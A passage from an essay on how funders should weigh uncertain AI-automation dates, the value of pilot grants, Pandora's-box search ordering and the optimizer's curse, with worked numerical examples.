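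Neither ratio is solid. The rows for concentrated power and other catastrophes, which have the most explicit reasoning behind them, alone would give ratios of only 1.04 and 1.06. The rest comes from the rows about values and reflection, where Taylor calls her numbers "illegible guesses" and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his estimate for reflection. Both authors started out expecting later dates to lead to better futures. They concede that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first, and they consider the general point about the value of the future more important than their numbers.

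A person choosing between the 2027 and 2035 scenarios on leverage alone should choose 2027 if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% or 54% more in that scenario. Researchers and policymakers who can start at once may meet this condition, but MacAskill and Taylor doubt that funders do, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2028. By 2035, the field could have grown gradually. Slower progress might also bring a period when AI systems can do a human researcher's job but remain under human control, and a funder could then run as many of them as it could afford.

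This argument applies to very large sums. A funder with $200,000 for an established team that needs two more engineers needn't consider how the field would absorb billions, and its position is closer to the researchers'.

For work on improving the future rather than preventing a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour 2045. They think humans are more likely to avoid a takeover at later dates, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. They aren't sure whether the improvements would be easier to make. Understanding and resources should grow, but the AI safety community may lose influence if governments take control of AI projects or the leading projects move to China.

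### Adding the odds

MacAskill and Taylor deliberately leave aside how likely each date is. To add this, let p be the funder's credence in a date, R the reduction in takeover risk its money could achieve if the date is right, and V the value of the future in the table's last row. The expected good is p × R × V, so the early date deserves the next dollar only if

R₂₀₂₇/R₂₀₃₅ > (p₂₀₃₅/p₂₀₂₇) × (V₂₀₃₅/V₂₀₂₇)

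Suppose the funder gives 40% credence to automation around 2035, 20% to automation by the end of 2027, and the rest to other dates. To do as much good as a grant aimed at the 2035 scenario, a grant aimed at the 2027 scenario must then cut takeover risk by 2.58 times as much (2 × 1.29) on Taylor's figures, or 3.08 times as much (2 × 1.54) on MacAskill's. For example, a cut of 0.01 percentage points in the 2035 scenario would be matched by a cut of about 0.03 points in the 2027 scenario.

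The optimist's ratio of 3.4 from the logistic example would exceed this threshold, and the pessimist's would be far below it. For most funders, the odds will also matter more than the difference between the two authors. If this funder thought the dates equally likely, its threshold would halve.

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, from Coefficient Giving's Substack, has a similar calculation with different inputs. It is based on when people will make the decisions that matter most, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. Some of those decisions will come years after automation. The post uses weights from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then assumes that work has three times as much leverage before 2029 as in the two middle periods, and a third as much after 2036. Multiplying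 and rescaling to 100% gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period before 2029 has the strongest case for present effort even though it is the least important.

In Multiplier's example, someone considers a master's degree that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Under Greenblatt's weights, they would gain 18 points (40% of 45) and lose 15, so the degree is worthwhile. Under the leverage-adjusted weights, they would gain about 17 and lose 44. A funder choosing between scholarships and salaries for people already at work faces the same trade-off.

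The result depends heavily on the multiplier of three. If the multipliers were 1.5 and two-thirds instead of three and one-third, the period before 2029 would get 24% of the total rather than 44%. Multiplier warns that its figures may be quite wrong, because they come from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. The figures are also demanding by MacAskill and Taylor's standards. If a saved future is worth 1.29 to 1.54 times as much at the later date, early spending has threefold leverage only if it reduces takeover risk roughly four to five times as much as later spending does. Guesses like these need correcting before a funder relies on them, especially when a grant looks good only because of them.

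### The dispute over "Broad Timelines"

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that experts disagree too much about when AI will transform the world for anyone to plan around a single date. He thinks people should spread their credence over a wide range of dates. His own median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a century away. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for early dates, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field or writing a book.

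Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have much effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, the book keeps 80% of its value, so it has to be only 1.25 times as good as a project that takes effect immediately. Ord accepts that work on AI safety may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it, in which case the book would have to be better still. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

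Greenblatt replied that most people should focus on early dates even if they think a wide range of dates is plausible. According to Multiplier, he gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Besides the arguments from neglect, danger and ease of targeting, he expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if automation comes late, and thinks work aimed at late dates would be less useful if it comes early. He is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the effort should go into improving the future rather than preventing a takeover, and that work on improving the future has more leverage at later dates.

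Work for the less likely date can be worth much more if it would also help at the other date. If a project for either date does 100 units of good when its own date is right and none otherwise, the funder with credences of 20% and 40% can expect 20 units from the early project and 40 from the late one. If the early project would keep half its value at the later date, around 2035, its expected value also rises to 40, even with no advantage in leverage. Forethought accepts that researchers recruited for an early date can move to other problems if the date passes. But some work for later dates has to start now, so a funder can't always fund work for the early date first and leave the rest until afterward.

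The dates also matter to funders who don't work on AI. A grantmaker who funds meat alternatives argued in 2026 that colleagues in animal welfare and global health should prepare for transformative AI if they think it has a 25% to 60% chance of arriving within five years. The grantmaker compared this with 2023 and 2024, when health and climate funders mostly failed to plan for Donald Trump's return to office, which had a roughly even chance of happening. His administration then dismantled the American aid agency USAID. Some readers thought anyone who took these dates seriously should consider moving to AI work altogether.

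For a funder who stays, the effect depends on the grant. A bed net lasts about three years, so unless the date is very early, it will do most of its good beforehand. A farm-animal campaign that needs fifteen years would lose much more of its value. Other grants may gain value. If AI would make factory farming cheaper and harsher, for example, an early ban on the technology involved would do more good.

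### When the unlikely date becomes likely

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its view of the early date within a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI, which is close to MacAskill and Taylor's full automation.

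Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

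Suppose the funder partly defers to them, raising its credence in 2027 from 20% to 50% and cutting its credence in 2035 from 40% to 20%. The bar for funding the 2027 scenario falls from 2.58 or 3.08 to 0.52 or 0.62, so the next dollar should go there even if it would reduce takeover risk by only two-thirds as much as in the 2035 scenario. But the funder would then be funding the scenario it considers more likely.

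But a funder who waits for more evidence has less time to act and may face more competition. MacAskill and Taylor were writing almost two years before the end of 2027, and by December 2026 less than thirteen months remained. A two-year training programme can do almost nothing for that scenario, so it fails the test however likely the scenario is. A grant that lets an existing team rent more computing power next month may still pass. Other funders read the same forecasts, and if they all start funding work on the early date, that work will no longer be neglected.

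It is also unclear how far the funder's credence should move. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he thinks people are updating too quickly. He argues that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusts informal polls in which the company's staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep frontier AI, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

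Those objections are reasons to assign 2027 a lower probability. Tadepalli's other main objection, which concerns leverage, is that automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Progress in other fields may have to wait for data that is slow to collect. In that case, even if AI research is automated in 2027, there could still be several years for grants to reduce the danger, and the training programme would be worth considering again.

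Before deciding how much weight to give each forecaster, the funder can work out which probabilities would change its decision. Suppose a grant would reduce takeover risk 1.5 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. Funding work on the 2027 scenario is then the better choice if 2027 is more than 0.86 times as likely as 2035 on Taylor's figures, or more than 1.03 times as likely on MacAskill's. Both thresholds are close to 1, so the funder only needs to decide whether the two dates are about equally likely.

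A funder persuaded by the November forecast now considers 2045 the less likely scenario. Suppose it gives 2027 a 50% chance and 2045 a 10% chance, and wants to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover. If humans had a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover in the 2027 scenario and a 90% chance in the 2045 scenario, that difference would make the grant worth 1.5 times as much in the 2045 scenario, but the 2027 scenario would be five times as likely. To do more expected good in the 2045 scenario, the grant would still have to improve the future more than 3.3 times as much there, and MacAskill and Taylor weren't sure that it would improve it more at all.

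## When does the chance to learn justify funding a long shot first?

A long shot that isn't worth funding on present odds may still be worth testing. Suppose a funder has a budget of 100 and an established programme that does 1 unit of good per unit of money. It could instead fund an untried alternative, which it thinks has a 10% chance of doing 8 units of good per unit of money and a 90% chance of doing none. Spending the whole budget on the alternative has an expected value of 0.1 × 8 × 100 = 80, so the established programme, at 100, is the better choice.

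But suppose a pilot costing 5 would show for certain whether the alternative works. If it works, the funder puts the remaining 95 into it and does 760 units of good. If it doesn't, the funder puts the 95 into the established programme and does 95 units. The expected total is 0.1 × 760 + 0.9 × 95, or 161.5, even if the pilot does no good of its own. The funder should pay for the pilot despite being 90% sure that the alternative won't work.

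### What a pilot is worth

The value of information is how much better the funder expects to do by choosing after it sees the result than by choosing now. For a free pilot, this is

E[max E(u | s)] − max E(u)

where u is the good done, s is the pilot's result, and each maximum is over the ways the funder could spend its money. To calculate the left-hand term, the funder works out its best choice after each possible result, then averages over the results. The right-hand term is the value of its best choice today. With a perfect pilot the terms are 170 and 100, so the information is worth 70. It can't be worth less than zero, because the funder is free to ignore the result.

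Bickel and Zan (2009), in *Resource Allocation and the Value of Information*, define the value of information as the most that a decision-maker should pay for it. Here that is 41.2, since a pilot at that price would leave 58.8 to spend, and 58.8 × 1.7 is 100. The two figures differ because the pilot's price comes out of money that could have gone to a successful alternative. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that, within a single decision, the two measures rank sources of information identically only when the utility function is linear or exponential. A funder that maximises expected good has a linear utility function, so it can use either measure to rank them.

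Real pilots can give wrong results. Suppose this one gives a positive result 60% of the time if the alternative works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a positive result is then 0.06 + 0.18, or 24%. A positive result raises the funder's credence from 10% to 25% (0.06/0.24). At 25% the alternative is worth 2 per unit, so the funder switches to it. The expected total is 0.24 × 95 × 2 + 0.76 × 95, or 117.8. The pilot is still worth its cost, even though three out of four positive results are false alarms.

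If the false positive rate is 50%, a positive result raises the credence only to 11.8%. The alternative is then worth 0.94 per unit, still less than 1. The funder therefore gives the money to the established programme whatever the pilot shows, ends up with 95, and loses the 5 it spent on the pilot. With a true positive rate of 60%, the false positive rate must be below about 47% for the result to change the decision, and below about 41% for the pilot to recover its fee.

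The perfect pilot is worth its fee of 5 if the funder's starting credence is between about 0.75% and 70%. Below that range, success is too unlikely to justify the fee, and above it, the funder should skip the pilot and put everything into the alternative. The information is worth most at a credence of 12.5%, where the two options are equally good. Bickel and Zan cite a 1982 proof by Mehrez and Stulman that, in accept-or-reject decisions generally, information is worth most to a risk-neutral decision-maker when accepting has an expected value of zero.

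The funder also needs enough money left after a pilot to benefit from what it learns. With a total budget of 10, it would have 5 left after the perfect pilot and could expect 8.5 units of good, fewer than the 10 it would get by skipping the pilot. To come out ahead, it needs a total budget of at least 12.1 for the perfect pilot, or 25.8 for the pilot with a 60% true positive rate and a 20% false positive rate. A smaller funder could still justify the cost if it published the result and a larger funder would act on it.

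A large budget is also not enough if the alternative can't use it. If a successful alternative could absorb only 10 units of money before its returns fell to those of the established programme, the perfect pilot would raise the expected total only to 102, and the imperfect one would lower it to 97.4. A funder that justifies a small grant by what it might learn should therefore be able to say what result would change its plans and how much money it would move.

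### When a little information is worth nothing

The useless pilot illustrates a result that Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984, that the first small amount of information can have no marginal value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that someone choosing among a few options usually has a range of beliefs over which the same option is best. News that keeps their beliefs inside that range is worthless. Here the established programme is best at any credence up to 12.5%, and the funder starts at 10%.

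A pilot that is equally accurate whether or not the alternative works provides no information at 50% accuracy. At 56% it is still worthless, because a positive result would raise the funder's credence that the alternative works to just under 12.4%, short of the 12.5% needed to justify switching to it. Above 56.25%, each additional percentage point of accuracy is worth 1.6 units of good, so the pilot earns back its fee of 5 at a little under 60%.

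Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that if the first small amount of information is worth nothing, the marginal value of information must rise over some range, unless the information is useless in any amount. That makes exploratory funding different from most of the spending in the portfolio argument, where the first dollar does the most good. A funder that halves the size of a trial to save money may lose all of the trial's value, and ten underpowered pilots may be worth less than one with adequate power.

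But the result depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far beliefs are expected to move, for example by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. On this measure, if the funder can choose the most useful test that provides a given amount of information, even the first small amount has some value, and the marginal value never rises. If the funder gets the least useful test, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

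A funder with little to spend on learning does better to look for a result that would settle the question, even if that result is improbable, than for a weak hint in either direction. In the pilot example, a pilot with 55% accuracy is worth nothing. A test that comes out positive for only 1 in 125 alternatives that work, and never for one that doesn't, reduces entropy by about the same small amount. It will almost certainly find nothing, but a positive result would be conclusive, so the test is worth 0.56 units of good.

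### Learning about the method or about the scenario

Doubts about the rain and doubts about the breeder lower the rice grant's expected value in the same way, but they affect what the foundation can learn differently. Suppose the alternative does its 8 units of good per unit of money only if a scenario happens and a method works, which are independent and have a 10% chance of both occurring. Funding it outright is worth 80 however the doubt is divided between the two, but the value of a test depends on that division, as these expected totals show for perfect tests costing 5 each.

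| Chance the scenario happens | Chance the method works | Total after testing the method | Total after learning whether the scenario will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 95 | 161.5 |
| 20% | 50% | 123.5 | 152 |
| 50% | 20% | 152 | 123.5 |
| 100% | 10% | 161.5 | 95 |

Most grants test whether a method works. The plant breeder can flood a paddy to see whether the rice survives, but the trial won't show whether the valley will get wetter. If the only doubt is about the rain, as in the top row, the trial is a waste of money. The funder can't use the 161.5 to justify it, because that figure is for a different kind of test.

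A grant can still be a useful experiment if the funder doesn't know how much good the work would do in its scenario. Suppose the chance of the scenario stays at 10%, but the payoff if it happens has a 25% chance of being 20 per unit and a 75% chance of being 4. The average is 8, so the work is still worth only 80 if funded outright. A perfect pilot that reveals the payoff raises the expected total to 118.75. If the payoff turns out to be 20, the work is worth 2 per unit even with a 10% chance of the scenario, and the funder should put all its money there, even though it has learned nothing about the odds.

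Learning about the odds usually takes a different sort of project, such as installing rain gauges or building climate models for the valley. In the case of AI, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was evidence about the odds. Forecasters would have learned nothing about the date from a successful grant to reduce the danger from early automation. A funder that defends a grant by its information value should say which of these uncertainties the grant would reduce.

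### Which long shot to test first

A funder with several untested options also has to decide the order in which to test them. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem that economists often call Pandora's box. Each box contains an unknown reward, and opening it requires a fee and perhaps some time. The searcher can stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

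In Weitzman's example, an organisation wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one new process. The alpha process costs 15 and takes one period to develop, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The omega process costs 20 and takes two periods to develop, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period.

The organisation should try omega, the long shot, first, even though alpha is cheaper and quicker, has a higher average reward, and can't fail completely. If it could develop only one process, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 compared with 19.7 for omega. But it can try one and then decide whether to try the other. If it starts with alpha and saves 100, it should stop. If it saves only 55, it should go on to omega, because continuing is worth slightly more, 56. Starting with alpha is therefore worth 55.9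 overall, while starting with omega and trying alpha only if omega fails is worth 56.3.

The reason to start with omega is easier to see without interest. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) works through this version. An organisation that starts with alpha will want to try omega whatever it finds, so it always pays both fees, and its expected gain is 75. If it starts with omega, its expected gain is 78, because it has a 20% chance of finding the 240 and not needing to pay alpha's fee of 15. This saves it 3 on average, which is the whole difference between the two orders.

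Weitzman's general rule gives each box a reservation price, which is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price, then the next highest, and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. For a project that yields a reward R with probability p, yields nothing otherwise, and costs c, the reservation price without interest is

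(pR − c)/p

The numerator is the expected net gain. If two projects have the same expected net gain, the less probable one has the higher reservation price and goes first. Suppose two projects each cost 10, and one has a 50% chance of yielding 60 while the other has a 10% chance of yielding 300. Both have an expected net gain of 20, but their reservation prices are 40 and 200, respectively. Starting with the 10% project is worth 38, compared with 37 for starting with the other.

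The reservation price does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. Without interest, it is 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. If alpha's worse result were 0 instead of 55, its reservation price would still be 70, although the project would be worth much less. The searcher opens a box early because it might contain something good enough to end the search, and that chance depends only on the highest possible payoffs.

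This argument supports testing large prizes early, but a low probability of success is not in itself a reason to fund a project first. When all the prizes are equal, the formula becomes R − c/p, and the project with the highest probability of success per unit of cost goes first. If a foundation needs one flood-tolerant rice, any variety that works will do, and all the breeders charge the same, it should start with the breeder most likely to succeed. A breeder with a 10% chance should go ahead of one with a 50% chance only if the trial costs less than a fifth as much.

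Even where the prizes differ, the case for the long shot can depend on small differences in the numbers. In Weitzman's original example, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56, after accounting for interest. If omega's prize were 235 instead of 240, alpha should go first. If the interest rate were 15%, the organisation should develop alpha and stop there. The rule relies heavily on the size of an improbable prize, which is often the least reliable number a funder has. The funder therefore needs to shrink noisy estimates before ranking projects by them.

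### How well does the search model fit grantmaking?

Weitzman warned that his rule depends on its assumptions more than one might expect. One assumption is that the searcher keeps only the best prize, which is sometimes true for a funder. It was true in the pilot example, where returns were constant, so the best option would take all the remaining money. It is also true of rival solutions to the same problem, such as two kinds of rice. But if a better rice and a flood warning system both succeed, the valley can have both. When benefits add up, the two projects, each with an expected net gain of 20, are worth 40 together in either order, so there is no special reason to fund the long shot first.

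Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, asked whether a similar rule could handle payoffs that depend on everything the searcher finds. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, such a rule is always optimal only if the problem can be restated as Weitzman's. This still allows each project some benefit of its own, provided that the rest of the payoff comes from the best project alone. The funder can then subtract the expected side benefit from the project's cost. If a pilot costing 5 is expected to do 2 units of good in the villages where it runs, the funder should rank it as if it cost 3. When successes interact in more complicated ways, no simple ranking is guaranteed to be optimal.

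Weitzman also assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Grants often break this assumption in a way that favours exploration. If ten laboratories propose to use the same untested gene technique, a trial at one changes the prospects of all ten, so it may be worth funding first even if that laboratory's own project is ordinary. Weitzman thought this plausible but could find no simple rule for it, and later work suggests that none exists. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Chawla and colleagues showed that when rewards can be correlated arbitrarily, no efficient method of maximising the net reward can guarantee a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would achieve.

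Correlation among sources of information has the opposite effect. Bickel and Zan cite Clemen and Winkler's finding that even modest dependence between sources can greatly reduce the value of consulting them. Two reviewers who have read the same reports may tell a funder little more than one would.

The searcher in Weitzman's model opens one box at a time. A foundation that makes grants once a year would need ten years to test ten ideas this way, so most funders test several at once. They pay for some pilots they could have skipped, but they may lose little. If the organisation in Weitzman's example started alpha and omega together, its expected gain would be 55.9, only 0.4 less than under the best sequence.

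In the model, one must also open a box before taking it, whereas a funder can expand a programme without a pilot. Doval (2014), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, shows that this difference can change which box to open first. Suppose a student has places at two schools, and each visit takes 0.25 off the student's payoff. School A has a 25% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of being worth 2 and a 25% chance of being worth 5. School B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. If the student has to visit a school before enrolling, the student should visit A first. If not, the student should visit B first. If B turns out to be worth 0, the student can accept A unseen and skip the second visit. If B is worth 3, visiting A is worthwhile because A might be worth 5.

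Doval therefore gives each box a second number, the backup value, which measures how good the box is to take unseen. A solid programme with a high backup value may be best left uninspected, as something to fall back on. But suppose all the boxes have the same inspection cost and average reward, and can be ranked by how spread out their rewards are. Doval proves that the riskiest box, the long shot, should then still go first, because it is the most useful to inspect and has the lowest backup value.

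Finding the best policy with this extra freedom is computationally hard in general. But Beyhaghi and Cai report that Guha and colleagues showed a searcher can always get at least 80% of the best achievable result by fixing in advance the order of the boxes and which ones to inspect before taking.

Funders can also stop a project partway through, which Weitzman's original model doesn't allow. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) analyses projects that a funder can review whenever new information comes in. Suppose a project's laboratory stage costs 2 and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, a field stage costs 20 and has a 50% chance of producing a benefit worth 100. A funder that committed to both stages at the outset would spend 22 for an expected benefit of 10. A funder that pays for the field stage only if the laboratory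 stage succeeds has an expected net gain of 4 (−2 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 − 20)), provided it does stop after a failure.

Weitzman's rule applies with little change to this sort of staged search. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a project has to pass through every stage before anyone can use it. Each project gets a new reservation price at each stage, and the searcher always works next on the project with the highest current price. A promising laboratory result can therefore move a long shot up the list, and a poor one can move it below projects that nobody has started.

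All of these models require probabilities. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2025) consider a searcher who can't supply them and instead tries to minimise her greatest possible regret. As the number of boxes grows, she becomes less likely to open any of them, for fear of searching the wrong ones. If she also allows for any possible correlation among the rewards, her worst case is that at most one box contains a prize, and beyond a certain number of boxes she refuses to search at all. A foundation following this rule would fund less exploration because it had received more proposals. That seems a good reason to use even rough credences, which the foundation can at least use to decide where to begin.

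### Ranking projects or refining estimates

A funder with many proposals can also improve its decisions without running pilots, by making better use of the estimates it has. Jeffrey Keisler tested this in 2004 by simulating portfolios of projects with uncertain values. He compared funding projects at random, ranking them on existing estimates, and refining the estimates before ranking. Ranking often added more value than the more expensive step of refining the estimates.

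Bickel and Zan use an example of ten projects of equal cost, with values that average 10 and have a standard deviation of 2.5. A funder that can afford five and picks them at random can expect a total value of 50. If its existing estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the true values, choosing the five with the highest estimates raises the expected total to about 55.5. Further research that improved the correlation to 0.8 would raise the total to about 57.4. Ranking the projects by existing estimates therefore adds about 5.5 at almost no cost, while the research adds less than 2 more.

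Bickel and Zan also proved that, when values are symmetrically distributed and the funder spends its whole budget, information is worth most if the budget covers half the projects. A funder that can afford all of them, or none, has no choice to make. In the same example, information with a correlation of 0.8 adds about 7.4 to the value of a random choice when the funder can afford five projects, but only about 3.1 when it can afford one or nine.

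The outcomes of long shots are not symmetric, so both results fit them less well. If ten independent proposals each have a 10% chance of the same large success, the existing estimates are identical, and a funder can rank the proposals only with new information. Perfect information about all ten would be worth most to a funder that could afford two of them rather than five, because more than two are unlikely to succeed.

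In *Components of Portfolio Value of Information*, Zan and Bickel (2013) separate the value of ranking projects better from the value of being able to exclude some, and identify conditions under which ranking matters more. A funder that must spend its budget this year gains mainly from a better ranking. If it can save money for next year, it also gains from learning that none of the remaining proposals is good enough.

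### Information that arrives too late

A pilot takes time, and the work it is meant to guide may have to be finished before the scenario arrives. Suppose the scenario is five years away and the alternative's payoff shrinks in proportion to the time the pilot takes. The alternative then does 6.4 units of good per unit of money after a one-year pilot, instead of 8, and 4.8 after a two-year pilot. The established programme loses nothing by waiting. The expected totals, compared with 100 for no pilot, are as follows.

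| Length of the pilot | Perfect pilot | Pilot with 60% true and 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 161.5 | 117.8 |
| 1 year | 146.3 | 108.7 |
| 2 years | 131.1 | 99.6 |
| 3 years | 115.9 | 95 |
| 4 years | 100.7 | 95 |

The value of learning from the imperfect pilot falls steadily at first, then disappears well before the deadline. The pilot stops being worthwhile at just under two years. After three years, even a positive result no longer justifies switching to the alternative, so the information is worthless. By contrast, Rötzer (2015), in *Now Or Never*, describes the usual assumption that the value of being able to invest later in a time-limited research project fades gradually as the end date approaches.

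A longer trial is often more accurate, so the funder has to weigh what it would learn from another season of trials against what it could still do with the knowledge. In this example, a perfect three-year pilot is better than the imperfect one-year pilot, 115.9 to 108.7, but a perfect four-year pilot is worse.

A deadline also weakens Weitzman's case for starting with the long shot. He compared a binding time limit to a limit on the number of boxes the searcher can open, and expected it to favour less risky boxes. In his example, an organisation with time to develop only one process should choose alpha, because starting with omega makes sense only if there will be time to try alpha when omega fails.

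For funders concerned about AI, this means an early scenario leaves the least time to explore. A one-year pilot that began in December 2026 would finish too late to guide much work on the 2027 scenario. The funder has to decide using its current credence, or pay only for tests that take weeks. It will eventually learn at no cost whether the scenario arrives in 2027, but by then it will have no time left to prepare.

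If automation arrives around 2045, there is time for several rounds of pilots. The best pilots to fund early are those whose results would still apply to later systems and those for work that would take many years, since a late answer about such work would be as useless as it would be if automation arrived in 2027.

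## How should a funder treat payoffs that are themselves guesses?

In the pilot example, the funder knew that a successful alternative would do 8 units of good per unit of money, but real funders have to guess. If a funder cares only about expected good and is making a single grant, too small to use up the best opportunities, it needs only the mean of its guesses. If the flood-tolerant rice is equally likely to save the harvests of 1,000 or 7,000 families in a wet valley, the foundation can value it as if it would certainly save 4,000.

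The mean payoff can be hard to estimate even when the middle guess is easy. Suppose the breeder's middle guess is 4,000 families, but she thinks the true number could be ten times lower or ten times higher. The mean is above 4,000 because the large payoffs raise it more than the small ones lower it. If the possible payoffs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and she is 95% sure of her range, the mean is about 8,000 families. If she is only 80% sure, it is about 20,000. Few people could say which of those two confidence levels better describes their own.

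A funder also has little to check its guesses against when a scenario is unlikely. The foundation can count the families its canals served last year, but if the valley stays dry, it will never learn how the rice would have fared in a flood. Even careful estimates can be unstable, as MacAskill and Taylor found when they tried to value futures by date.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among rough guesses causes a further problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate's errors average out to zero.

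*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through examples of how choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to overestimating its value. Suppose three grants are all worth 0, and the funder's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three, which the funder picks, averages 0.85. With ten grants, the highest averages 1.54.

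This is true because the chosen grant's estimate is at least as high as the truly best grant's, and its true value is no higher. The funder therefore overestimates the chosen grant by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. Since the error on the best one averages zero, the overestimate of the chosen one averages zero or more.

When grants differ in true value, the choice depends less on luck. If the three true values are one standard error apart, the funder picks the best grant 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54 standard errors. The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction reported a mistake in the simulation, so the curse shrinks more slowly than they first thought as the differences between grants grow.

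The size of the curse also depends on how the errors are related. Two grants for the same scenario rely on the same probability estimate, so a funder that overrates the chance of floods overrates both flood grants and can still rank them correctly. For rival scenarios, the errors tend to run in opposite directions, because overrating the chance of floods means underrating the chance of drought. If two grants are equally good, and each is equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by 1, the funder overestimates the one it picks by an average of 0.5 when the errors are independent, 0 when they always match, and 1 when they are always opposed. The curse therefore tends to be worse when a funder compares a likely scenario with an unlikely rival than when it compares two grants for the same scenario.

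The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer's curse is too much optimism about the chosen grant, rather than a bad choice (*The optimizer's curse*, 2026). If all the estimates are equally rough and the grants come from the same pool, the grant with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others, because the rougher ones can be too high by more.

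In the blog post *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" charities. Both groups had the same spread of true effects, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative group. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Funding the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the charity with the highest estimate overall.

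### Correcting an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average each estimate with what the funder would have expected before doing the analysis. When true values and errors both follow bell curves, the formula is

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = 1 / (1 + error variance / variance of true values)

The prior mean is the average value of grants of this kind, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. A rougher estimate gets a smaller weight w.

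Suppose a funder measures grants by value per dollar, after accounting for its credence in each scenario. True values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The funder estimates one grant at 2, with an error of 0.5, and a more speculative one at 5, with an error of 3. The first estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so its corrected value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The speculative estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so its corrected value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The speculative grant now ranks below the first and would need an estimate of 9 to match it.

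This result depends on the prior, as the same two grants show under different assumptions.

| Mean of true values | Standard deviation of true values | Grant estimated at 2 (error 0.5) | Grant estimated at 5 (error 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

With a prior mean of 1, the speculative grant has the higher corrected value once the standard deviation of true values exceeds about 1.6. It also has the higher corrected value in the bottom row, where the funder expects more from grants in general, because the prior mean has a weight of 0.9 in the speculative grant's corrected value and only 0.2 in the other grant's.

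A funder can't take its prior directly from the estimates in its own files, because estimates include errors and so spread more widely than true values. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors one of 3, the estimates will have a standard deviation of about 3.2. A funder that mistook this for the spread of true values would be using the fourth row of the table and would choose the wrong grant. As titotal points out, the cases with good data on true effects are mostly those where uncertainty was small to begin with. When advisers disagree about a payoff, the difference between their estimates gives some idea of the error, though they may all be wrong in the same direction.

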